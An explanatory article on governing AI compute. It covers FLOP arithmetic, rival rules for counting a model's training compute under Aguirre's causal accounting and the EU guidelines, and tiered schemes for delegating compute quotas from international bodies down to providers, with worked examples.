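# Tracking and allocating AI compute through tiers of licensing and accounting

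## What AI compute is, and why it can be licensed

Compute is the processing work that computers do to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. People also use the word loosely for the chips that do this work. The most capable AI models need a great deal of compute, which comes from expensive physical machines, so governments have begun to use it to regulate AI development. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, and the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than a set amount of compute.

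More ambitious proposals would license compute through several levels of authority. An international body or a state would set limits, regulators and data-centre operators would pass on shares of the permitted compute, and each level would report use to the level above. Almost none of this exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that existing government rules rely on compute figures that companies report about themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

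### Chips, data centres, training and inference

AI chips are processors that carry out many simple multiplications and additions at once. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images and researchers adopted for AI around 2010 to 2012. NVIDIA sells the most, and Google designs its own kind of AI chip, the TPU. A single chip is of little use for a large model, so developers connect thousands of them into a cluster with fast networking and house it in a data centre, an industrial building with heavy power and cooling equipment. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which much of the later literature draws on, describes clusters of tens of thousands of chips in buildings that can cover several football fields and cost up to several billion dollars.

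Developers use these machines for two kinds of work, training and inference. Training produces a model. The computer passes large amounts of data through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and changes them until the network performs well. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question. One training run takes far more computation than one answer, but a popular service answers hundreds of millions of people, so inference also adds up to a large amount. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues thought that most AI compute already went to inference. But the split can be more even at a leading company. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates who has how much compute, puts OpenAI's 2025 split at roughly half for research and training and half for inference (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). Many chips can do either job, so counting chips doesn't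 show which one they are used for.

### Totals, rates and the H100

Every proposal uses two easily confused units. FLOP is a total count of floating-point operations, which are individual steps of arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of those operations per second. Many documents write the rate as "FLOPS", which looks like a plural of the total. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses the total to describe the compute that went into a training run and the rate to describe what a cluster could do. Rules about models usually need the total, whereas rules about data centres usually need the rate.

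The usual reference chip is the H100, which NVIDIA announced in 2022. NVIDIA (2022) gave the chip's peak speed as about 1,000 trillion operations per second, or 10^15 FLOP/s, in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. NVIDIA now lists 1,979 trillion for the same chip and arithmetic, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips part of the calculation. The ordinary ("dense") figure is half as high.

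No chip works at its peak for long. It waits for data, and it waits for other chips. Engineers therefore measure model FLOPs utilisation, the share of peak speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives more than 40% as the target for training and lists 46% for PaLM, a large Google model that trained on 6,144 chips. With 40% as the assumption, the size of a cluster for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a figure that appears often in policy, follows in four steps:

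- Useful speed of one H100: 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s.
- Seconds in 100 days: 100 × 86,400 = 8.64 × 10^6.
- Work of one chip in 100 days: about 3.46 × 10^21 FLOP.
- Chips needed: 10^26 ÷ (3.46 × 10^21), or roughly 29,000.

At NVIDIA's maximum of 700 watts each, those chips draw about 20 megawatts. With cooling, networking and other overheads, the whole facility draws perhaps twice that.

The answer is sensitive to the 40%. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) measured 56% on H100s, at which rate about 21,000 chips would do. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives only 21% for steady pretraining on the newer B300 chip; H100s running that poorly would have to number about 55,000. The 56% comes from a run on just 128 chips, and larger clusters lose more time to communication, so it is a generous figure for a frontier run. Still, an inspector who knows only the number of chips and the number of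 days could misjudge the operations by a factor of two or more. (The rules for deciding which operations belong to a model raise further difficulties, which are separate from this one.)

Since fleets mix many kinds of chip, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak rate in dense 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. The ratio for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100s. The conversion above used 16-bit peaks instead, though for most chips the ratio hardly changes. The method compares only the chips' specifications, and Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy for real performance.

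Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.2 million. The 29,000 chips in the example would be under 2% of OpenAI's chips and about 0.2% of those running worldwide.

### Four properties that make compute governable

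Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than AI's other inputs (data, algorithms and skilled people) because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain.

Large clusters are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before storage and cooling, and its builder has to obtain permits and a power connection. Satellite images show most large data centres. Sastry and colleagues concede that an owner might put one underground or inside another industrial site. They also note that most data centres run AI alongside other work. Locating a data centre therefore does not identify the model running in it.

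Compute is excludable, meaning that someone can keep others from using it. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user, and while one user occupies it nobody else can have the same processing time. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict, because a published file or idea can spread at almost no cost. In the 1970s the United States tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. A trained model is also a file, and a thief who copies it needs far less compute to run it than its developer needed to train it. Control over chips is therefore strongest before and during training, which is one reason Sastry and colleagues want to regulate development as well as use.

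Compute is also quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and communication bandwidth, whereas nobody has a comparable measure of a research team's talent. Sastry and colleagues write that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified." This is fair for hardware on a known site but too strong for the compute behind a particular model, and they acknowledge in a footnote that methods for measuring training compute are not fully standardised. Ansari's finding about self-reported figures also suggests that compute is easier to measure than to verify.

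The supply chain is the property that has changed most since 2024. Sastry and colleagues identified the Dutch company ASML as the only maker of the machines that print the finest chip patterns, the Taiwanese company TSMC as the manufacturer of the large majority of advanced AI chips, and NVIDIA as the designer of over 90% of data-centre GPUs. The design stage now looks less like a monopoly. Voronoi's *Ranked* puts NVIDIA's share at about 65.5% of the H100-equivalents shipped in the last quarter of 2025, with Google a clear second. The two percentages are not strictly comparable because the older one excludes non-GPU chips such as Google's, but a regulator has to deal with both kinds of chip.

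Ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together holding 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A licensing authority would therefore have few large owners to deal with, at least for now. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that countries may eventually build their own chip industries, which would remove the chance of control through a central supply chain. Ansari sees this as a problem of timing. The on-chip devices that a treaty would most need require an estimated 18 months to four years of development and another four years to spread, and manufacturing may not stay concentrated for much longer than that.

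### Registering, reporting, licensing and allocating

Writers on compute often run together four measures that ask different things of a company. The 29,000-chip training run helps to keep them apart.

Registering chips creates a record of who holds them and where. Under the registry that Sastry and colleagues discuss, chip makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer, and auditors could trace a missing batch to the last registered holder. Each chip would carry a unique identifier, though how to attach one cheaply without harming the chip remains an open question. At the international level, the registry is still only a proposal. It would show that a company has 29,000 H100s at a certain site, but not whether they are training a model or recommending videos. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore treats locating chips and verifying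 their use as separate tasks.

A duty to report compute use does not restrict that use, but it supplies part of what the registry leaves out: how much computation took place, for whom and, in some schemes, for what purpose. Cloud companies already log chip-hours to bill their customers, and the example would appear in such a log as about 70 million chip-hours. Ansari rates these records as usable for monitoring today, but notes that each company sees only its own customers and that the records exclude chips on a developer's own premises. As a legal precedent, US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required notice of very large training runs and clusters until a new administration revoked it in January 2025.

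A licence is a permission that the issuer can refuse, limit or withdraw. It can cover the possession of chips or an activity such as a very large training run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) outlines a design in which chips would require a cryptographically signed licence before such a run. An authority would grant the licence after an audit, and because the licence would expire, the authority could revoke it by declining to renew it. The design could also require signatures from a majority of a group of governments. This kind of licensing is only a proposal, but US export controls already restrict the possession of chips.

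Allocation determines who gets how much of a limited supply. Public programmes such as the National AI Research Resource in the United States and EuroHPC in the European Union already allocate time on government-funded machines on a modest scale. Allocation differs from licensing because one holder's share leaves less for the others. An authority could license every developer that passes an audit and still leave some of them without chips. A developer with an ample allocation might also lack permission for a particular run.

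The proposals divide these powers among several tiers. States would agree limits through an international body, and each state would turn its limit into law. A national regulator would issue licences and collect reports. Compute providers, which run data centres and rent them out, would apply the licence terms to their customers. Developers would do the computing and account for it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that providers should act as intermediaries between developers and regulators. The international tier is the least developed, since proposals for it have not gone beyond concepts and early negotiation.

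### What compute stands in for

Limits on AI compute are meant to reduce risk. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) explains that more training compute tends to bring more capability, and more capability can bring more risk. Compute is therefore a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), governments accept this indirect measure because they often learn what a model can do only after its training or even its release, whereas a developer can estimate the compute before training starts.

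There is good evidence, within limits, that more compute makes AI models more capable. Researchers have found "scaling laws", regular curves along which a model's error on its training task falls as compute, data and model size grow. The curves predict particular skills much less reliably, since these can improve suddenly. They also hold only for a given method, and methods improve, so a fixed amount of compute yields more capability each year. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* reports that OpenAI put less compute into the final training run of GPT-5 than into that of GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on post-training, the refinement that follows the first long pass through the data. GPT-5 probably took more compute if the experiments during its development are counted, so whether it is evidence against using compute as a measure of capability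 depends on whether those experiments are included.

The link between capability and risk is looser. A small model trained on biological sequences may be dangerous in one narrow field even if it falls far below any general compute limit, which is why Executive Order 14110 set a threshold a thousand times lower for such models. A capable model's risk also changes if it is stolen and no longer sits behind a company's access controls.

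How much these weaknesses matter depends on what a government uses the compute figure for. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute thresholds for duties such as registering a large system, which give the government information about the field and place little burden on a developer whose system is misclassified. For rules that restrict what a developer may do with a model, it asks for careful weighing of costs and benefits and for criteria that regulators can change. This more demanding standard applies to refusing a licence or reducing an allocation.

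## Counting the compute behind a model or an output

A licence for a training run of up to 10^26 FLOP needs a rule for deciding which operations belong to the run. A developer may train a model on text that another model wrote, start from weights that another company released, and refine the result in several stages. Including or excluding these earlier computations can change the total more than tenfold. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called for a common accounting standard because companies had none for compute, although they share rules for financial accounts. The European Union has since issued guidelines for counting the compute behind models that its AI Act covers. Broader definitions, which would trace a model's ancestry much further back, have been proposed but not adopted.

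### Following an output back to its causes

The broadest definitions are in *Keep the Future Human*'s *Appendixes* (2025), where Anthony Aguirre sets out the accounting for the caps on AI compute that he proposes. He starts from a single output, such as an answer to a question, and defines four quantities:

- Compute causal graph: for an output O, the set of digital computations for which a different result could have changed O.
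- Training Compute: all the compute, in FLOP or another unit, in the causal graph of a neural network. It covers data preparation, training, fine-tuning and any other computation in the graph.
- Output Compute: all the compute in the causal graph of one output, including the Training Compute of every neural network that contributed to it.
- Inference Compute Rate: in a series of outputs, the compute that goes into the next output divided by the time between the two, for example in FLOP/s.

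The causal graph deliberately includes any earlier computation with a physical path to the output, unless there is a clear reason to think it made no difference. The count also goes back through every AI system that supplied data or other input, and stops only where a human has significantly changed the material. The count for a fine-tuned model therefore includes all the Training Compute of the model it started from, and the count for a distilled model, a smaller "student" that learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher", includes all the teacher's Training Compute.

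An example shows how Output Compute differs from the Inference Compute Rate. Suppose a developer used 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model with 300 billion active parameters (the weights it uses for each token, which is a word or part of a word). Producing one token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 6 × 10^14 FLOP. The Output Compute of that answer is 3 × 10^25 plus 6 × 10^14 FLOP, which is practically equal to the Training Compute. If another answer of the same length follows ten seconds later, the Inference Compute Rate is about 6 × 10^13 FLOP/s, because the training compute is included in both totals and cancels out.

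For a model that runs steadily, Aguirre approximates the rate as the speed of the whole cluster. But a cluster may serve thousands of unrelated conversations, and his definition leaves unclear whether they form one series of outputs or thousands. His proposed inference cap is 10^20 FLOP/s, about 100,000 H100s at peak speed. Each conversation at a large provider would fall far below this cap, but all of them counted as one series would exceed it.

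It is also hard to judge when a human has changed something "significantly", since a person might correct two words in a machine-written page or rewrite most of it. Another version of recursive accounting avoids this judgement by setting a date. The developer adds up all the compute in the model's causal history back to September 2021, including base models and any model that wrote part of the training data, but does not have to account any further for data that provably existed before then. Dates are easier to prove than human effort, but the exemption does not cover newer text, even if a person wrote all of it. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) point out that an auditor can hardly tell whether a data set contains machine-written text, let alone which model wrote it. Either version of the recursive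 rule would depend on records that developers mostly do not have.

### What the European guidelines count

The European Commission (2025) stops counting much sooner. Under its guidelines, the provider of a large general-purpose model should count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and in particular all compute that directly updates its parameters. If the provider trains on synthetic data (data that an AI model generated) and the data are not public, it must also count the compute used to generate them. This includes data it discards, so a provider that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten counts the compute for all 100. If a provider builds a model by merging or reusing existing weights, it also counts the compute used to train those weights.

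A provider need not count compute used to generate public synthetic data, run evaluations, or run experiments that improve the model only through what people learn from them. It can also leave out compute used to train a teacher model for distillation or auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores outputs during training.

Erben and colleagues propose instead counting a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Searching for one good move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11, so counting only the training would miss more than 99% of the work. The search counts under their rule because the games depended on the state of the network at that moment and would have been much less useful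 to another model.

By the same reasoning, they leave the generation of synthetic text out of the total if any developer could reuse that text. They concede that this fits poorly with the AI Act, whose recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count. The Commission's boundary between public and private data fits the recital better, though it also has odd effects.

### Estimating the total in practice

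Once a developer knows what to count, it can estimate the amount from its hardware or from the design of the model. The hardware method reverses the calculation for the 29,000-chip run, with N chips running for L seconds at peak speed H and average utilisation U:

C = N × L × H × U

*EngGPT2* (2026), a report on an open language model, calculates training compute from about 235,000 hours of work on NVIDIA's A100 chips. Each chip ran at 21% of its peak speed, or 65.5 trillion operations per second. The main training stage took 235,000 × 3,600 × 6.55 × 10^13, or about 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Later stages bring the total to 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, about 0.6% of the 10^25 FLOP at which the AI Act presumes a model has high-impact capabilities.

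The architecture method needs no record of the chips. In a forward pass the model processes a token, at a cost of about two operations per active parameter. In the backward pass the computer works out how to adjust the weights, which takes about twice as many. With P active parameters and D training tokens, the total is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A more detailed calculation that accounts for long training texts gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. The formula needs adjusting for other designs. In a mixture-of-experts model, for instance, P includes only the parameters used to process a given token.

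The two methods agree less well with each other. Erben and colleagues compared them on the 23 models for which both were possible and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They want developers to report both estimates, since a large gap may reveal undercounting, and to compare the geometric mean of the two with the threshold. (Their annex recommends the harmonic mean instead, but at a ratio of 1.4 the two means differ by only about 1%.) The European Commission accepts any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer whose true total was 1.25 × 10^25 could thus report 9.7 × 10^24 in good faith and stay under the threshold. That is tolerable for a duty to notify, but if a licence imposed a hard cap, the issuer would have to decide who bears the risk of such an error.

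Utilisation is the least reliable hardware input. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a family of models, applies the European formula to each training stage and estimates the larger model's utilisation from runs of a smaller one. The values range from 85% in continued pretraining to 35% ± 16.5 points in a stage of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The 85% is far above the usual range for model FLOPs utilisation, so it may instead be the share of time the chips were busy, which would make the compute total too high. The guidelines call for "GPU utilisation" without specifying which measure.

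The counting rules also conflict with the hardware method. Erben and colleagues prefer chip records for regulation because they cover everything that ran, whatever the technique, and reveal little about the model's design. But an inspector can't tell from the records whether a forward pass generated training data or tested the model. The more exceptions a rule contains, the more the inspector has to rely on the developer's own description of what each job was for.

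Published totals already have this problem. *Limite 1B* (2026) uses the architecture formula to plot compute for several small models and warns that the totals cover different training stages. The count for its own model leaves out reinforcement learning, and the count for one competitor covers only a middle stage of a trillion tokens. These figures are adequate for a rough chart, but a regulator could not safely use them to rank the models.

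### Weighting operations by number format

Halving the number of bits a chip uses to store each number typically doubles its operations per second, at some loss of precision. A developer that moves from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic therefore has an operation count about twice as high for the same chips running for the same time.

One recursive proposal corrects for this with "standard FLOPs". An 8-bit multiplication counts as 1.0, a 4-bit one as 0.7, a 16-bit one as 1.2, a 32-bit one as 1.3 and a 64-bit one as 1.33. A cluster that could do 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic would use up 1.2 × 10^26 of its allowance. In 8-bit arithmetic it would do 2 × 10^26 operations and use up 2 × 10^26, so switching formats would raise its count by two thirds instead of doubling it. The weights are only examples, and ideally they would come from training runs that differ only in number format.

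The European Commission counts every operation equally. The limited evidence favours this simpler rule for the common formats. According to Erben and colleagues, a model trained in 32-bit arithmetic performs only marginally better than one trained in 16-bit arithmetic with the same number of operations. The difference between the proposed weights for 8 and 16 bits is also smaller than the Commission's 30% margin of error.

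Compute is harder to count for extreme formats. Some experimental networks replace most multiplications with single-bit operations, and Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to 0.16 for these networks. A run that would otherwise count as 3 × 10^25 FLOP would then count as 8 × 10^23. However, they derive the 0.16 from the energy each operation consumes, not from the number of operations. If such a network learned as well as an ordinary one, the conversion would put a frontier model far below the threshold without making it less capable.

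### One small model under two rules

Suppose a developer trains a base model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It uses the base model to write training text for a smaller model, trains the smaller model on that text with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and fine-tunes it with another 10^23 FLOP.

Aguirre's causal accounting includes the training of the base model, which served as the teacher, in the smaller model's total. That total is 3 × 10^25 + 2 × 10^24 + 10^23, or 3.21 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the European threshold of 10^25. The European Commission's guidelines exclude the teacher's training, which leaves 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifth of the threshold.

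Both sums still omit the compute used to generate the text. Suppose the base model has 300 billion active parameters, the smaller model has 33 billion, and the text is 10 trillion tokens long. Training the smaller model on the text takes six operations per parameter per token, or about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating the text takes only forward passes through the larger model, at two operations per parameter per token. That comes to 2 × 3 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the compute used to train the smaller model.

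| Rule | What counts | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre, causal graph | base model, writing, training, fine-tuning | 3.81 × 10^25 | yes |
| European Commission, text kept private | writing, training, fine-tuning | 8.1 × 10^24 | no |
| European Commission, text published | training, fine-tuning | 2.1 × 10^24 | no |

The middle row is close to the line. If the developer kept only half of the text it generated, writing would cost 1.2 × 10^25 and the total would rise to 1.41 × 10^25, above the threshold. Publishing the text would bring the figure back down to 2.1 × 10^24, with exactly the same model at the end. The Commission's reason for the exemption is that developers may be unable to tell public synthetic data from other public data, which is fair to those who merely find the data online. It makes less sense for the company that generated them. (Had another company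 done the fine-tuning, it would not have taken on a provider's duties, since by the European Commission's *General FAQ* this requires more than a third of the original training compute.)

Neither rule measures the smaller model's capability very well. Distillation passes on some of what the teacher learned, so 2.1 × 10^24 is probably too low. Causal accounting always gives the student a higher total than its teacher, even if the student is much weaker. It also counts all of a teacher's training compute, however little the teacher contributed. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a small project that used about 16,000 H100-hours, plus some 40,000 calls to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed Google model, to prepare the models that wrote its training data. Read literally, causal accounting would add all the compute Google used to train Gemini to this project's total, an amount the researchers have no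 way of knowing. Their own table of compute omits the calls. A workable recursive rule would need some minimum below which a teacher's contribution does not count, and Aguirre does not offer one.

### Discarded runs and work outside the final run

The choice of what to count besides pretraining mattered less when the European Union drafted the AI Act. Pretraining then took 90 to 99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI, so counting the rest differently would hardly have changed the total. Distillation, synthetic data and training for reasoning after pretraining have since grown, which leaves more room for dispute over the total.

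Failed and exploratory runs are the largest item that most rules ignore. The European Commission exempts them because they help only through the lessons people draw from them, and Erben and colleagues regard them as contributions to the field in general. Aguirre also leaves out trial models, but only if a human decided to discard them. If a program launched 100 runs and kept the best, all 100 would belong to the causal graph by his definition, because a different result in any of the other 99 could have changed the choice. His exemption will therefore shrink as developers automate more of their research.

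Developing a model takes a large amount of compute beyond the final training run. Denain and Wu, in Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, describe that run as the last step after experiments at several scales, generating data and training models that are never released. In *It's All Training*, producing the final data set took about 6,100 of the 16,000 GPU-hours, and exploratory development took the rest. Generating data used more than twice as many hours as training.

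The industry's own guidance, the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute, also concentrates on end-to-end training and leaves out discarded branches. The objection to this narrow scope is that it rewards a developer for moving work out of the official run and into "experiments". Firms could also split the work between them. If one generates the data and its partner trains the model, each may stay under a threshold that their joint project exceeds, unless the rule treats formal partners as a single developer. New techniques will open more such gaps, so both the counting standard and the threshold need regular revision.

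Whether to count discarded runs depends on what the total is for, so estimating a model's capabilities and allocating compute require separate figures. A total that excludes discarded runs is defensible as a rough guide to what one model can do, because the lessons of an experiment benefit many later models and nobody can divide them up fairly. An authority that allocates a limited supply of compute has to count failed runs as well as successful ones, because both occupy the same chips for the same hours.

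### Safety work

Counting the compute used for safety work could discourage a developer just below a threshold from doing another round of safety training. The European Commission addresses part of this concern by exempting evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, because these diagnose a model without changing its weights. Safety training still counts because it modifies the model.

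Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training from the count, because it is difficult to tell apart from capability training and often improves capabilities too. Direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP on the 405-billion-parameter Tülu model, against some 4 × 10^25 for the original training. Exempting one part in 80,000 would barely reduce the developer's total, and it would invite others to describe ordinary fine-tuning as safety work. The balance could change if safety training comes to use a larger share of compute. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, put about 20% of the compute for its R1 model into post-training, mostly to improve reasoning, but exempting a share that large would also create a much larger loophole.

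The same Tülu example shows a limit of any compute count, since that tiny addition raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues warn that such methods can greatly improve particular skills that matter for risk. They would let developers omit minor operations from detailed reports if these stay below 20% of the total, but the regulator could ask about any of them.

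### A base model with many descendants

Counting a base model towards its descendants is reasonable when an inspector looks at one of them, but adding the descendants' totals together counts the base model's compute repeatedly. Suppose ten companies each fine-tune the same base model of 3 × 10^25 FLOP with 10^23 FLOP of their own. Under causal accounting, each of the ten models has a total of 3.01 × 10^25 FLOP, and these totals add up to 3.01 × 10^26, about ten times the 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP actually performed. With a thousand such descendants, the sum would be more than 200 times the actual compute.

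Double counting can also arise within a single model. When a developer merges several specialised versions of one base model, Erben and colleagues count the base once and add the compute each version needed on top. If a developer instead combines ten separately trained models of 10^25 FLOP each into one mixture-of-experts model, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, which gives 10^25 FLOP. They admit that a developer could hide compute this way. The European Commission counts the training of all the weights in the combined model, which gives 10^26 FLOP.

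A national total has to add up individual computations, counting each one once, in the place and period in which it happened. Compute providers' billing logs are closer to this than any list of model totals. A register of models could still support both a national total and a total for each model if each entry recorded only the compute that the model's developer added, and listed the models it started from or learned from. An inspector could then follow the links to find all the compute behind one model, and a statistician could add up the entries without counting any earlier model's compute twice.

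## Delegating authority over compute through tiers

An international body that limits compute would not run the data centres and could not supervise every training run itself, so all the major proposals delegate part of the work to states, regulators and companies. The proposals differ in how much discretion they give them. A state that enforces a fixed ban has little to decide, but a state that receives a share of the world's compute can choose which of its companies get it.

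### Three forms of delegation

- Delegated enforcement: the upper tier sets one rule for everybody, and the lower tier applies it to those under its authority. The lower tier can't relax the rule or trade it away.
- Delegated quota: the upper tier gives the lower tier an amount of compute, which the lower tier may use, keep or divide among those below it.
- Vouching: the lower tier assures the upper tier that those below it meet some standard, and the upper tier relies on this assurance instead of examining them itself.

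Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes delegating enforcement to national regulators, who would assess risks, approve training runs in advance and collect usage reports from data centres. An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor their work. Under a delegated quota, the agency would also have to decide how much compute each country gets, which is much more contentious.

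Vouching already exists in law. According to the blogger Scott Alexander in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, US export rules of January 2026 require chip makers to obtain bank-style identity checks from their customers and to prove that these customers check their own customers. This saves the upper tier much work, but mistakes accumulate from tier to tier. If three parties in the chain each judge correctly 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). A provider also earns money from the customers it vouches for, so its errors may not all be honest mistakes.

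One regime can combine all three forms. A state might receive a quota, enforce an international ban on the largest runs, and let providers vouch for their smaller customers.

### The condition for dividing a quota

A holder that may subdivide its quota has to satisfy one condition:

own use + shares passed down + reserve ≤ quota received

If every holder satisfies this condition, the whole system stays within the original limit. When the condition is added up over all holders, each share appears on the left side as something one holder passed down and on the right side as something another received. The shares cancel, so total use plus total reserves cannot exceed the quota at the top. Each tier can check the level directly below it, so none needs to see the whole tree. If one provider breaks the condition by five units, it can push the total at most five units over the limit.

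Suppose an international body has 100 units of compute. It gives 40 each to State A and State B and keeps 20 in reserve, perhaps for countries that join later. State A uses 4 units in its own laboratories, holds 2 in reserve, and divides the remaining 34 among three compute providers, which get 18, 10 and 6. These amounts add up to the 40 units State A received (4 + 2 + 34). A fourth provider could get at most the 2 units in State A's reserve, unless another holder gave up some of its units or the international body released some of its reserve.

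The rules also have to define the quota's unit, which determines whether a holder can save unused compute for later. A quota in FLOP/s doesn't allow this, but under a quota in FLOP per year, a holder with enough chips can save up and use most of the year's allowance in a few months.

Neither kind of quota limits how much of the compute goes to a single model. State A could put all 40 of its units into one training run without breaking the condition. A government worried about very capable models would therefore need a separate cap on each run, and most published proposals start with such a cap.

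### Issuing more than one holds

Customers rarely use their full share all the time, which tempts a provider to promise more compute than it has. Suppose the provider with 18 units promises 1.5 units to each of 20 customers, or 30 in all. If each customer computes at full capacity half the time, independently of the others, average use is 15 units. But use exceeds 18 units whenever at least 13 customers are active at once, which happens about 13% of the time under the binomial distribution. With 200 customers promised 0.15 units each, use would exceed 18 units only about 0.2% of the time.

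Both figures depend on the customers acting independently, but AI developers often don't. A rival's new model could prompt them all to resume training in the same week, and use would reach 30 units however many customers share the compute.

The consequences depend on what a unit stands for. If units are chips and the provider has only 18 units' worth, some customers wait in a queue and no limit is broken. If units are permissions and the provider owns more chips than its quota covers, the work can go ahead. State A would then use 4 + 30 + 10 + 6 = 50 units against a quota of 40. If State B stayed within its own quota of 40, the world total would be at most 90, and an inspector who checked only that total would find no violation. If State B's largest provider did the same as State A's, the two states would use all 100 units, including the international reserve of 20. Releasing the reserve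 could then take the total to 120.

Strictly enforcing the condition when a holder issues shares would prevent this, but it would leave compute idle whenever customers used less than they held. The alternative is to let holders issue too much and block any use that exceeds the quota of the tier above. Blocking use this way requires a meter that the upper tier trusts and that works before a job starts, since an annual report would reveal the overrun too late.

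### Nested accounts on shared supercomputers

Supercomputer centres already use this second arrangement. Many do so with Slurm, an open-source program that decides which jobs run on a shared machine and when. An administrator sets up a tree of accounts, for instance with a university at the top, then departments, projects and individual users. Each account can have a limit on the processors in use at one time and another on total processor-minutes. When a user submits a job, Slurm checks the group limits of the user's own account and of every account above it. A project with minutes left still has to wait if its department has run out.

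The centre can also appoint coordinators, who can add users and sub-accounts and set limits within their own branch. Slurm lets the limits of sibling accounts add up to more than their parent's limit. A department with 1,000 processor-hours could allow each of five projects 400, but the department's own limit would still stop them at a combined 1,000. With an optional "safe" setting, Slurm starts a job only if the remaining allowance covers all of it. Without this setting, Slurm may start the job and kill it when the allowance runs out, which would matter a good deal for a training run that takes months.

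Slurm is good evidence that nested quotas are technically easy to administer, but much weaker evidence that they would work between states. With Slurm, one centre owns the machines, runs the scheduler and keeps the log, and users who object have no hidden supercomputer to use instead. Slurm also records processor time but not whether a job trains a language model or simulates the weather, so a centre that cares about the purpose has to ask before it grants the time.

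The US National Science Foundation's ACCESS programme, which has allocated research computing since 2022, requires more detailed applications for larger allocations. It has four request tiers. *Explore* offers up to 400,000 credits for a brief project description, and *Discover* offers up to 1.5 million for a one-page proposal. *Accelerate* offers up to 3 million, for which applicants write up to three pages and a panel judges the merits. *Maximize* has no fixed ceiling, but proposals run to ten pages and the programme considers them only twice a year. Researchers exchange their credits for time on specific machines run by separate centres.

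A licensing authority could also match the depth of its review to the size of the project, since examining every small project in detail would take more effort than it is worth. The comparison applies only to the depth of review, because ACCESS gives away public computing time, while an AI company that owns its chips would be asking permission to use its own property.

### Who sets the limits

No government has adopted any of the six main proposals for a chain of authority over compute. Aguirre's proposal, Keep the Future Human, gives an example in which the US government first asks companies to stop training runs above a cap, then sets up a national system of registration and reporting. After that, the United States, China and other countries with advanced chip factories create an international agency on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency and its members agree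 on limits, which then become legally binding in each member state. The agency can lower the limits as algorithms improve, or raise them if developers can guarantee safety.

*A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, likewise combines national licences with an international commission that would oversee the thresholds.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the decision to far fewer parties. The agreement is meant to delay superintelligence, possibly for decades. Superintelligence here means AI that surpasses humans at every cognitive task. An Executive Council of the United States and China would govern the agreement and could admit other powerful states. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and their verification. Scher and colleagues keep the council small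 so that it can change the rules quickly. As a result, most member states would have to enforce limits they had no vote on.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* focuses on how often limits should change. A panel of experts would meet regularly to revise them, and regulators would be able to act quickly, just as the European Commission can already update the AI Act's compute threshold without a full vote of Parliament. The panel could lower a threshold when a model reached a given score on broad capability tests with less compute than earlier models needed. But the tests are imprecise, so the panel would have to leave a large safety margin.

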